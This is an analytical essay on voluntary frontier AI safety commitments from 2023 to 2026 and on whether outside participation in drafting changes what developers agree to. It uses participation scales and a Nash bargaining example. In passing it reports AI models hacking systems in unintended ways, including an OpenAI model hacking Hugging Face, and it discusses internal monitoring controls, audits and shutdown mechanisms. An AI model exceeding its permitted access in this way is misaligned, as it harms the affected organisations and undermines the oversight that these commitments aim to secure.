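# Outside participation in drafting voluntary AI safety commitments and its effect on what developers agree to and do

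## Voluntary AI safety commitments and how they bind

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a company's published promise, not required by law, to guard against some harm that its AI systems could do. Most of the companies discussed here are frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which build models at or near the highest level of capability. Since 2023, governments have several times called such companies together and issued a common text for them to sign. A government or other body that does this is called the convenor. The convenor and the companies usually draft the text themselves, but they sometimes include outside representatives, who speak for users, workers or a civil-society group rather than for a developer or a government. It is an open question whether including them changes what developers agree to or do.

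A commitment is voluntary if no law requires it, but a government may still put heavy pressure on a company that is legally free to refuse. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the US executive order of June 2026 expressly disclaims any mandatory licence or permit for new models. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, nonetheless describes the administration's framework for frontier models as de facto licensing, "voluntary" in name only, because in its view the president now controls when companies may release powerful models. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a company may think it unwise to refuse even if the order requires no licence.

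### From draft to outside check

A voluntary commitment goes through five stages, and something can be lost at each. The parties draft a text, and companies sign it. Each company then turns it into its own policy, because a page or two written for a dozen firms is too general to specify which test an engineer should run before a launch. The last two stages, in which staff follow the policy and someone outside the company checks, may not happen at all.

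Companies that signed the commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 each promised to publish a safety framework, a document setting out its policy for handling severe risks, before the next summit in France. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared three early policies of this kind in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three set conditions for halting development or deployment if the company's safeguards proved too weak, and provided for testing a model's full capabilities. The companies said only that they intended to explore accountability measures, such as oversight by third parties or boards.

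Stringency, uptake and compliance are separate measures of a voluntary commitment's success. Stringency is how much the text requires beyond what developers would do anyway. Uptake is how many of the relevant developers sign it. Compliance is whether signatories do what the text requires, regardless of what they report. A text that requires nothing new could have full uptake and compliance without changing what developers do.

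### What companies promised in the five main texts

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* lists eight. Companies promised to have people inside and outside the firm attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to share information about risks with one another and with governments, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, and publish reports on what each major new model can and cannot do. The last two commitments are looser. They are to research societal risks such as bias and to develop AI systems that help with problems like cancer detection and climate change.

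The law firm Slaughter and May saw little new in the commitments at the time. In *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, it noted that the companies would red-team their models before release anyway, and that the text lacked detail on what the testing would look like or who would do it. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, found that the text also did not settle how test results would affect the decision to release a model, or when a company should publish its weights for anyone to download.

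The scope was also narrow, and it differed between versions. Ee and O'Brien quote a definition that covers only models more powerful than "the current industry frontier". The archived White House text instead sets the threshold at the most advanced model of the company making the promise. Under the industry-wide definition, a company behind its rivals could release its best model yet without being committed to red-team it.

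The Seoul text, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is more demanding. Sixteen companies agreed to it, including Samsung, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. Each company commits to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and describe what it will do if a model reaches them. In the extreme case, it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", and may revise its approach later if it publishes its reasons.

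In point VIII of the Seoul text, signers agree to explain "how, if at all," they involve outsiders (officials, civil-society groups, researchers or ordinary citizens) in assessing the risks of their models, judging whether the safety framework is adequate, and checking that the company adheres to it. Because of the words "if at all," a company that involves nobody can comply in full by saying so. Any pressure to involve outsiders therefore has to come from embarrassment at the explanation. Point VIII also concerns how companies run their frameworks after signing, and does not say who should help to draft the next common text.

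Two years later, on 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document with four layers of control:

1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
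2. An internal team that verifies that those controls work and that the company fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the reports of everyone above.

Companies also promised to stop their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed such incidents. The external audit looks like the strongest layer, but its scope is modest. The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Because the company decides what its controls are intended to do, an auditor could pass a firm whose weak controls worked as designed, at least until the signers agree on the common standards that they promised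 to meet and discuss.

The Paris Call followed on 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Both states and companies signed it. In the version that the Dutch government published, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to put in place mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. They support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". All the parties agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. The wording is weaker on other points. Developers only "acknowledge" the danger that users will strip the safeguards out of open models. They also "recognize the importance" of continuous risk management and of reporting lines that protect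 internal researchers, which does not commit them to providing either.

Accounts of who signed in Paris differ. Government.nl lists nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, the tenth being Sakana AI. Google, Meta, the United States and China appear on neither list.

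The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026, are a borderline case of a voluntary AI safety commitment. King Charles convened AI leaders in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, ran confidential talks afterwards. There are ten principles (Constantin, *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, 2026). According to the foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), they call for AI that serves humans and the environment, "prudence at the frontier", human accountability, and a fair sharing of benefits and burdens. The foundation says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. Its announcement names contributors, including participants from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but mentions no signatories. It is hard to see what a company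 would have to do to break such a principle, so it is also hard to measure whether any company keeps it.

### What can hold a company to its word

None of these texts imposes a fine for noncompliance. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the Joint Commitment has no announced enforcement mechanism and that Trump was the one who described it as "morally binding." Companies might still have several reasons to keep their promises.

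One mechanism is reputation, which works only if people care about a breach and can see it. Many people do care. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of US respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. But some breaches are hard to see, so reputation enforces promises to publish much better than promises about conduct. Outsiders can easily check whether a company published a safety framework by the promised date, but almost none can tell whether its internal controls are "robust".

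Customers also have trouble seeing whether developers keep their commitments, but a business that buys AI services can insist on writing a commitment into its contract, which a court can then enforce. A customer without such a contract term can only switch to another developer, which is a weak threat if every serious rival signed the same commitments and keeps them equally badly.

Employees, by contrast, can see inside the company and can object, resign or talk to the press, but they may not be able to stop the problems they see. Duball relays a report by the New York Times, which had seen company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the company's AI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff knowledge did not prevent the incident, but it led to exposure afterwards. In Paris, governments promised whistleblowers confidential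 channels for raising concerns about systemic risks, which might bring such knowledge out sooner.

Investors care about a broken promise to the extent that it costs money. In the prospectus for its public share offering, Anthropic warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident. Duball fairly presents both as signs that litigation is a growing business risk, but the lawsuit rests on California's computer-crime law and could have been brought even if OpenAI had never signed a commitment. The risk of such lawsuits gives companies a reason to be careful, but only indirectly a reason to honour their commitments.

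Companies may also keep a promise in the hope of making legislation unnecessary, or to be ready when it arrives. The 2023 signers intended their commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, and the signers of the Joint Commitment accepted that lawmakers might codify it. In the United States, the threat of legislation is more credible from the states than from the federal government, where Trump opposes it and Congress is at an impasse. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws called recent incidents of AI agents hacking companies "a warning shot to us all". Ee and O'Brien worried in 2023 that voluntary commitments might block regulation instead of preparing for it. If so, signing would reduce the pressure on companies to comply.

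The remaining possibility is liability for misleading statements. Even a voluntary promise can break the law if a company makes it falsely. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and shareholders can sue over material falsehoods. It is unclear how well either route would work for a safety commitment, because vague promises are hard to prove false and a sincere promise that a company later abandons is not obviously a lie. Willingness to enforce the law also matters. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), reported that the White House had called for a review of FTC investigations begun under the previous administration. Duball noted that the FTC was not among the agencies Trump listed to deal with misuse of frontier models.

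### Three questions, and why the signed texts cannot settle them

Suppose a convenor does let outside representatives into the drafting. Their presence could make a difference in three places:

- (Text) Do developers agree to something different from what they would have signed otherwise?
- (Compliance) Do developers do more of what they signed?
- (Criticism) Do campaigners, workers and users object less afterwards, or object to different things?

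Campaigners who help draft a commitment might make it stricter, but fewer companies might then sign or keep it. Campaigners might also have no effect on the text but still criticize it less, because people find it awkward to attack a document they helped write. In that case, less criticism would not be evidence of a better commitment.

One way to study the effect of outside participation is to compare signed texts and see whether those with more outsiders involved are stricter. The Joint Commitment and the Paris Call are six weeks apart. The Joint Commitment came out of a meeting between a president and chief executives. Researchers and independent experts joined the discussions in Paris, and Stanciuc reports that research groups supported the result, including LawZero, a safety organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Developers in Paris promised shutdown mechanisms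 and disclosure of known risks, neither of which is among the four layers of the Joint Commitment. It is unclear whether the researchers' involvement explains this difference.

We can't tell from this evidence whether the drafting process explains the difference between the Washington and Paris texts. Google and Meta signed in Washington but not in Paris, and perhaps any text those two would have accepted would have been softer, whoever else was present. That would be a selection effect, a difference in outcome that comes from who chose to join or sign rather than from the process itself. Looking only at OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed both, doesn't solve the problem, because each text also had to suit everyone else involved.

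Commitments also differ in legal backing, meaning any law that rewards signing or keeping a commitment or penalises breaking it. In Paris, signers promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities establish or recognise. The value of that promise depends on which authorities have set standards and whether they enforce them. The Joint Commitment created no regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The effect of outside participation is even harder to isolate for the European Union's code of practice for AI models, because companies can use the code to show that they obey the EU's AI Act. A company that keeps the code may be responding to the regulator rather than to anyone who helped draft it.

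Adding more texts like these five would not help much, since no two of them differ only in who took part. The comparison could also be biased, because a convenor who already wants a demanding text is probably more likely to invite campaigners. Stricter texts would then tend to have more campaigners involved in drafting, even if the campaigners had no influence.

A controlled study would settle how outside participation in drafting affects what developers agree to and do. It would present two versions of the same promise, one drafted with outsiders and one without, to similar companies under the same law. There appears to be no such study of frontier AI developers. The nearest direct evidence comes from successive drafts of a single text, which show what changed after outsiders commented. Other industries have longer records of negotiated codes and agreements, but their lessons apply to AI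 only by analogy.

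## Who took part in drafting, and how much say they had

To judge whether outside participation changes a commitment, we need to know who took part and how. A consumer group that received the final draft the night before publication and a union whose lawyer rewrote a clause could both be called participants. A study that treated them alike could find almost no effect even if the union had changed the text substantially.

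### A scale of participation

The remedy is to sort representatives by what they were able to do. While a text is still in draft there are five main possibilities, listed here from the least influence over the wording to the most:

1. Learn what the draft contains.
2. Comment on it, with no assurance that anyone will act on the comment.
3. Attend the meetings where the parties discuss it.
4. Propose wording, which the others then have to accept, amend or reject.
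5. Block the text, because the convenor will not issue it without the representative's agreement.

Signing and monitoring come after the text is final, so they don't belong on a scale of influence over drafting. A group can sign a text it never saw in draft, or refuse to sign one after rewriting half of it. An auditor hired by a company to check its controls does monitoring but doesn't speak for users, workers or anyone else.

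It also matters who writes the draft that everyone else responds to, because people mostly comment on what a draft already contains. A campaigner may send in careful notes on twelve clauses and never think of one the drafter left out.

The idea of ranking participation by power comes from Sherry Arnstein, an American policy adviser who had worked on federal urban programmes. Her article *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) has eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Arnstein classed informing and consulting residents as tokenism if nobody guaranteed that officials would heed them. The top rung, where residents could in principle take over a neighbourhood programme, has no equivalent in voluntary AI commitments. A company can decline to sign whatever outsiders write, so the most an outside representative can have is a veto.

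Mona Sloane and colleagues raised a similar suspicion about AI in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), which warned of "participation-washing". An organisation does this when it consults people, changes nothing that matters, and then cites the consultation as a sign of its good faith. The charge is hard to prove in any particular case, because a convenor who considers a comment and rejects it for good reasons leaves much the same public record as one who never meant to listen. To tell them apart, outsiders would need to see successive drafts and the convenor's reasons for rejecting suggestions.

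### Where the five texts fall on the scale

There appears to be no public record of who wrote the five main AI texts of 2023 to 2026, but there is some evidence about who was present and who signed.

| Text | On record as taking part | What outside representatives did before publication | Their role afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | The White House and seven companies | Nothing on record | Companies may consult them |
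| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The UK and South Korean governments and sixteen companies | Nothing on record | Companies explain how, "if at all," they involve them |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | President Trump, the Speaker of the House and company leaders | Nothing on record | None specified |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | About fifty political leaders, AI executives, researchers and experts | Researchers and experts attended the meeting | Four groups signed |
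| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | King Charles's summit guests, then participants in confidential talks | Attended the September summit; role in the later talks unclear | Civil-society guests at the launch |

The best evidence on outside participation in drafting the 2023 commitments is a complaint about the finished text. In *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, Morar and Trivedi (2023), then analysts at the think tank New America, noted that the text limited civil society to consultation at the companies' discretion while the companies developed safety standards. They wanted advocates and academics to have "integral and visible roles" in turning the promises into standards, though they conceded that this might take longer. Their criticism concerns who helps carry out the commitments and does not establish who wrote them, but if campaigners did help write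 the text, they got little for themselves.

We don't know which of the people at the White House lunch behind the Joint Commitment, or which of their staff, wrote its text. Trump posted a seating chart, which put Jensen Huang of Nvidia on his right and Elon Musk on his left, according to an Associated Press report carried by NPR, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Duball describes a pact "forged between CEOs and U.S. President Donald Trump", which suggests that the companies had some say in it.

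NPR reported that Trump also promised to consult industry before naming someone to oversee the accord, and that he spoke of a committee of about ten people. The academics in that report appear only as commentators on the signed accord, so on the scale above they belong with those who learned about the text when everyone else did.

#### Did LawZero help to write the Paris Call?

The Paris call stands out because outside groups signed it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists four names under civil society: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri, a French institute for international relations. The list on Government.nl omits all four.

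A signature from a group like LawZero is partly a promise and partly an endorsement. Two of the declaration's three main commitments, to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to share information about incidents, apply to "policy makers, researchers and developers" together, so LawZero can keep or break its part of them. The third, to install shutdown mechanisms, applies to developers of frontier models, so LawZero can only endorse it.

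None of this shows that LawZero helped to write the declaration, and there appears to be no public record of LawZero or the other three groups proposing or changing a clause. The timing suggests that most of the writing happened before the meeting. Three days beforehand, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported that Macron had invited practitioners, researchers and industry figures to the Élysée Palace. The declaration refers to areas of consensus highlighted by "today's discussions", yet the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) was online by the evening of the meeting. Fifty people, many of them on a video call, could hardly have negotiated several pages of text in that time. Officials probably brought a draft, most likely written by the French presidency as host. LawZero may have marked up that draft beforehand,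 or it may have first read it on the day.

In the Canadian version, the parties want immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The French and Dutch versions add "verification" to that list. The simplest explanation is that someone was still editing the text around the time of publication. A safety group would be likely to ask for verification, but a government or a company that sells evaluation tools might equally have asked for it.

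We can learn even less from attendance than from a signature. Stanciuc reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. The United States did not sign, although Macron announced that everyone at the meeting had made commitments.

#### The Dumfries House talks

The Dumfries House Principles took longer to develop, mostly in private. At the September summit, King Charles's guests considered whether they could agree on a set of principles. According to the estate's own account, *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (D'Cruz, 2026), the summit included representatives of civil society, the technology sector and government. The Ditchley Foundation describes the same guests as leading voices from the AI sector.

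The Associated Press story *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (ABC News, 2026) says the principles were formulated after the first gathering, which means during the confidential discussions that Ditchley facilitated. Attending in September was therefore a chance to influence the agenda, but not yet the wording.

For the later talks, Reuters, in The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), names Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as developing the guidelines, along with unspecified "others". Ditchley's announcement adds Microsoft and Amazon but is unclear about who else contributed. It describes a Buckingham Palace reception for those who contributed to the principles, including participants from the technology companies, "as well as leading voices from government, academia, civil society and philanthropy".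 Those voices may have been contributors too, or they may have been additional guests. The second reading fits better with the rest of the sentence, which places them in "the wider conversation" about responsible AI. On either reading, Ditchley does not say that a civil-society group drafted anything.

Confidentiality is defensible because it lets an executive admit a weakness or suggest a concession without seeing it reported in the press the next day. But it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether a campaigner in the talks proposed half the principles or said nothing. Ditchley's own role is just as hard to determine. If it only managed the discussion, it acted as a mediator, a neutral body that helps parties to agree but cannot impose terms. If its staff also wrote the drafts, they may have shaped the principles more than any of the companies did.

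We can't attribute any sentence in the five texts to an outside representative. Outsiders may have written several, but drafters seldom publish the working papers that would show this.

### What companies do when the choice is theirs

The 2023 and Seoul texts both let each company decide how far to involve outsiders in carrying out its promises. The closest evidence on what companies do with that freedom comes from *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025), which compares what published guidance recommends with what people who build AI systems report doing.

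For the guidance, they collected 56 documents from 29 organisations, among them the OECD, the UN and Amnesty International, and left out anything that a private company had issued. They coded each passage on involving stakeholders, a term that covers anyone with an interest in a system, from its engineers to the people it affects. The documents gave five main reasons for doing so:

- to rebalance power over decisions
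- to understand the setting in which people will use the system
- to anticipate risks
- to build understanding and trust
- to let the public scrutinise and monitor the system

They then surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them for about an hour each. The survey mostly asked about one particular system the respondent had worked on, a sensible choice because people asked about their general approach tend to describe best practice. The practices reported were very different from those in the guidance, as companies involved stakeholders mainly for commercial reasons, such as making a product more valuable to customers or complying with rules. Kallina and colleagues concluded that established practice largely fails to deliver the benefits promised in the guidance, and that commercial incentives discourage companies from going further.

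Earlier research that they review found a similar pattern. A review of 80 academic articles about software built with outside stakeholders found that most projects gave those stakeholders no power over the core objectives. In another study, researchers interviewed practitioners chosen partly because they favoured public participation. Even these practitioners, who knew the theory, rarely saw it put into practice, and they often blamed the time and money it required.

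This study is limited evidence about frontier developers. Of the 130 respondents, 99 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The site had no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers relied on related skills and screening questions. They recruited across many industries and did not target frontier developers. The study is also about designing products rather than drafting commitments. Still, a company that consults outsiders mainly to please its customers has little commercial reason to consult a campaign group that wants it to delay a launch. I don't expect the words "if at all" to lead to much involvement by themselves.

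Kallina and colleagues also mention that organisations often write guidance on responsible AI with little input from the people who are supposed to follow it, and that practitioners complain it is too abstract to use. A commitment that campaigners drafted without engineers could also be too abstract to use.

### Who counts as an outsider

A trade union official is clearly an outside representative, but some other participants are much harder to classify. For these, it helps to ask who chose them, who pays them, and who could remove them for what they say during drafting.

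A safety researcher whom a developer sends to a drafting meeting speaks for the company, whatever their private worries. If colleagues had elected the same researcher, and the company could not dismiss them for speaking against it, the researcher would be a workers' representative. A researcher who owned shares in the company, as many technology workers do, would still have a financial stake in the outcome, because a promise to delay a profitable model would cost them money too.

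A charity's independence from the developers that fund it depends on how much of its income they supply. A charity that gets two per cent of its income from developers can offend them without much financial risk, but one that gets sixty per cent probably can't, and it may soften its demands without being asked. There is no obvious point at which such a charity stops being an outsider, so researchers should probably count it as one, record where its money comes from, and check whether their findings hold when funded groups are left out.

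Academics chaired drafting groups for the EU's code of practice. A chair may write the text, and so have more influence than any campaigner present, but a professor in that role represents no constituency and acts more like a mediator. If a group of professors produced a strict code, that would be evidence of what independent experts can achieve, but not of what user groups or unions can.

### The problem of representation

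The hardest case is a group that speaks for users who never chose it. Most people who use a chatbot have not heard of the organisations that campaign on their behalf, and could not vote out the leaders of those organisations if they had. A developer that would rather not have campaigners in the room might argue as follows:

1. (Mandate) Someone may speak for a group of people only if those people chose them or can remove them.
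2. (No mandate) Users of AI systems did not choose the campaign groups and cannot remove them.
3. (Exclusion) So campaign groups may not speak for users when a commitment is drafted.

Whether campaigners have a public mandate matters because they claim to speak for other people. Developers are also unelected, but a company needs no public mandate to make voluntary commitments about its own conduct.

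A better reply is that people don't need a mandate if they only want to comment or propose wording. Suppose a campaigner had read a draft of the Seoul text and pointed out that the words "if at all" would allow a company to involve nobody. Whether the campaigner was right wouldn't depend on who had elected them. The developers taking part have little reason to raise the point, and officials who want a signing ceremony on schedule may not raise it either. Campaigners are worth including because they look for problems that the other parties would prefer not to find, and those parties can still reject what they say.

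I think this reply succeeds, but it does not justify a veto. A group that can block a text is doing more than offering reasons. It can get its way even when its reasons are bad, so it matters a great deal whether the people it claims to protect would want the text blocked. A union has a better claim to a veto, because its members can vote its officers out. But that claim covers only its members and matters that affect them, and most users of AI systems belong to no comparable body.

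The reply also does not ensure that the right groups are present. The convenor normally decides whom to invite, and can choose groups that it expects to be agreeable or already knows. The four civil-society signatories in Paris were three organisations that work on AI safety and an institute for international relations. They could be expected to notice a weak clause on loss of control. But none of them was a union or a consumer group, and all four might well have missed a clause that was bad for call-centre workers. Convenors could reduce this problem by inviting several groups with different concerns, and by letting unions and user groups pick their own delegates.

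## How another party at the table can change what developers agree to

An outside representative who cannot block a text can still change it by persuading the other parties. A campaigner might point out a loophole the drafters had missed, and they might be glad to close it. But sometimes a developer wants to keep the loophole because closing it would cost money. The campaigner then has to offer the developer something in return.

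The argument that outsiders can get a stricter text by bargaining goes like this:

1. (Demand) Outside representatives want a stricter text than the developers and the convenor would write by themselves.
2. (Leverage) They can give or withhold something that developers value, such as their endorsement, silence, labour or information.
3. (No substitute) Developers can't get that thing more cheaply elsewhere.
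4. (Concession) So developers will accept a stricter text in order to get it.

### Strict about what?

Campaigners seldom join a negotiation to ask for weaker commitments, which supports (Demand), but they disagree about what a text should be strict about. A union may want notice before AI replaces its members, a child-safety group may want limits on what chatbots discuss with teenagers, and a safety researcher may want tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. If they all take part, the agenda gets wider, and developers can choose which demands to meet and will tend to choose those that cost them least. An annual report on jobs costs far less than a six-month delay to a new model, so the finished text could contain more promises than before and still require less of developers on the most severe risks.

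Some outsiders want looser commitments. User groups may complain that models already refuse too many harmless requests, and programmers who build on open models want companies to keep publishing model weights.

A wide agenda has the advantage of letting the parties trade. When they argue about a single issue, such as how long a company must test a model before release, whatever one side gains the other loses. With several issues, a developer can give way on a clause that matters little to it but a lot to a campaigner. Whether this helps with severe risks depends on who is trading. A safety group might give up a reporting clause to get a shutdown clause, but a union would more sensibly do the reverse, because its members didn't send it there to argue about shutdown. (Demand) is therefore true of particular groups and clauses, not of outsiders in general.

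### What outsiders have to offer

The most obvious thing an outside group can offer developers is its endorsement. This is unlikely to attract many subscribers when most users have never heard of the group, but it might matter more to legislators deciding whether a voluntary text is good enough, or to engineers choosing where to work.

A group that has spent months criticizing a developer can offer to stop in exchange for concessions, and the offer is worth more to a company in trouble. But the group can promise only its own silence, and other groups would be free to make the same criticisms. Such a deal may also be bad for the public. If the criticism was justified, people lose a warning and gain only the concessions the group won.

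Withholding labour is a stronger form of leverage, since a developer can't build models without researchers and engineers, who are expensive to replace. But only the staff can do this, so a union official with no members inside the company lacks that leverage.

Information poses a different problem because it is hard to trade for concessions without revealing it. If a campaigner says that clause nine has a fatal flaw, developers won't concede anything until they hear what the flaw is, and by then they already have the information. A well-informed representative may therefore improve a text a good deal without gaining any bargaining power.

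### Cheaper endorsements

In AI, (No substitute) currently looks like the weakest premise, because developers can get approval from other prominent supporters and don't obviously need a campaign group's as well. In September 2026, six developers won a president's approval for the Joint Commitment, and there is no record that any campaigner had to agree to it. In December, several of the same companies had a king's approval for the Dumfries House Principles. The director of the Ditchley Foundation credited the gathering to the King's "unique convening power", and in the foundation's announcement Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, called the principles a welcome contribution.

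A developer that does want an outside group involved in the drafting can look for one that asks for less. Convenors and developers have many groups to choose from, and the groups that want to take part know this.

A defender of the argument could reply that some endorsements are more valuable than others. Nobody can learn anything about a particular text from the approval of a group that approves every text companies show it. Approval is more valuable from a group that often refuses, and a developer can't easily get it for a weak text because the group would lose its reputation by approving one. This reply is good when the audience knows each group's record. Legislators' staff and specialist journalists might, but most customers and voters don't.

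### A worked example

Even if all three premises hold, a developer will concede only what is worth less to it than what it gets in return. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to calculate how much it would concede, now called the Nash bargaining solution. The solution is the agreement with the largest product of the parties' gains, where each party's gain is how much better off it would be than if they failed to agree. A deal that leaves one side with almost no gain has a small product, so the method tends to avoid lopsided results. Nash proved that no other rule satisfies a short list of conditions he thought reasonable, such as that the parties leave no mutual gain unclaimed and that bargainers in identical positions do equally well.

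The numbers in this example are illustrative. Let *s* be the stringency of the text. A convenor who wants a strict text gains *s*. A developer would gain 6 from signing a text with no requirements and 1 less for each unit of stringency, so it gains 6 − *s*. The product of their gains is *s*(6 − *s*), which equals 9 − (*s* − 3)² and is therefore largest at *s* = 3, where each party gains 3.

Now suppose an outside group offers to endorse the text, and its endorsement is worth 4 to the developer. The developer's gain rises to 10 − *s*, and the product *s*(10 − *s*) is largest at *s* = 5. Half of the endorsement's value has gone into a stricter text, and the developer keeps the other half.

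| Situation | Product of gains | Resulting *s* |
|---|---|---|
| No outside group | *s*(6 − *s*) | 3 |
| Endorsement worth 4 | *s*(10 − *s*) | 5 |
| Endorsement worth nothing | *s*(6 − *s*) | 3 |
| Endorsement worth 4, developer's outside option worth 4 | *s*(10 − *s* − 4) | 3 |
| No outside group, developer's outside option worth 4 | *s*(6 − *s* − 4) | 1 |

If (Leverage) is false, the endorsement is worthless and doesn't change the text. The text also depends on the developer's outside option, which is what it gets if it doesn't sign, for example by joining a friendlier pact elsewhere. If that option is worth 4, the text falls back to *s* = 3 even with the endorsement. The group has still achieved something, because the same developer would have accepted only *s* = 1 without the endorsement. Comparing the finished text with an ordinary pact would miss this effect entirely.

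The developer gains 3 from the pact without the group and 10 − *s* from the pact with it, so if the group demands more than 7, the developer prefers to sign without it. The pact without the group is arguably a more realistic fallback than no pact at all, and starting the calculation from there gives (*s* − 3)(7 − *s*), which is also largest at *s* = 5.

The convenor in the example cares only about stringency, but many convenors also want a signing ceremony. Suppose any signed text, however weak, is worth an additional 2 to the convenor. The product without a group becomes (*s* + 2)(6 − *s*), and *s* falls from 3 to 2. With the group's endorsement, *s* falls from 5 to 4. The group still raises stringency, but a convenor that badly needs signatures gives up part of that gain.

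The example also puts everything on a single scale, which leaves out the problem of a wide agenda. Suppose the endorsement raises *s* from 3 to 5, but the developer uses 3 of the 5 to address the group's concerns about jobs and teenagers, leaving 2 for severe risks. The convenor alone would have got 3 on severe risks, so outside participation has made the text stricter overall but weaker on severe risks.

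### Stricter texts and fewer signatures

A convenor usually wants several developers to sign, and some developers value signing more than others. Suppose three firms value signing, including the endorsement, at 10, 7 and 4, and each unit of stringency, *s*, costs each firm 1. All three sign at *s* = 3, but only two sign at *s* = 5, because signing would then cost the third firm more than it gains.

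It is unclear which result is better. Multiplying stringency by the number of signatories gives 9 for the weaker text and 10 for the stricter one, but this treats every firm as equally dangerous. The firm that stays out may be the one with the most to change, in which case the convenor has got better promises only from companies that were already careful.

One refusal can also lead to others. A firm that skips a test can release its model before the rivals that run it, which makes signing less attractive to them. Suppose each absent rival lowers the value of signing by 3. At *s* = 5 the least keen firm stays out, which reduces the value of signing for the middle firm from 7 to 4, so it stays out too. With two rivals absent, the keenest firm also values signing at only 4, so nobody signs. A convenor could prevent this by making the promises take effect only once every major developer has signed,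 but that would give the most reluctant one a veto.

Real developers seem to differ this much. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five of them. Anthropic wants a new agency that could block the release of a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would build up an existing federal testing centre, but does not address whether the centre could halt a release. Google proposes that developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body. Meta rejects review before release, arguing that even a month's delay could make the United States lose its lead, and does not mention external audits.

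A company that already wants a law requiring outside tests gives up little by promising to allow them. Meta would give up more, which may be partly why it also refused to sign the European code of practice. But a firm's policy statements are an imperfect guide to what it will sign. Meta joined the Joint Commitment, which includes an external auditor, when the president asked.

Many developers appear to have signed the Dumfries House Principles, which commit them to very little. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement named no signatories, but LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites a BBC report that they included Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. Google is missing from the published lists for the Paris Call, in which developers promised shutdown mechanisms. This is consistent with stricter commitments attracting fewer developers,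 but it is weak evidence because Google could have had many other reasons to prefer the principles, including that they came from a king and the Paris Call from a French president.

### What a mediator adds

In the worked example, everyone knows what everyone else would accept, but real negotiators hide this. A developer that would accept *s* = 5 may say that its limit is 2, while a campaigner who would settle for 4 insists on 8. Both would accept anything from 4 to 5, but whichever side reveals its real limit first gives the other a reason to ask for more.

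A mediator can look for terms that both parties would accept without revealing either one's position to the other. The mediator usually starts by meeting each party privately to ask what it needs and why, and promises not to pass on the answers without permission. The mediator then writes a single draft of the whole agreement. The parties only say what is wrong with it, and the mediator keeps revising it in response. They have to accept or reject it only when the mediator can't improve it any further. American mediators worked this way between Egypt and Israel at Camp David in 1978, and went through more than twenty drafts.

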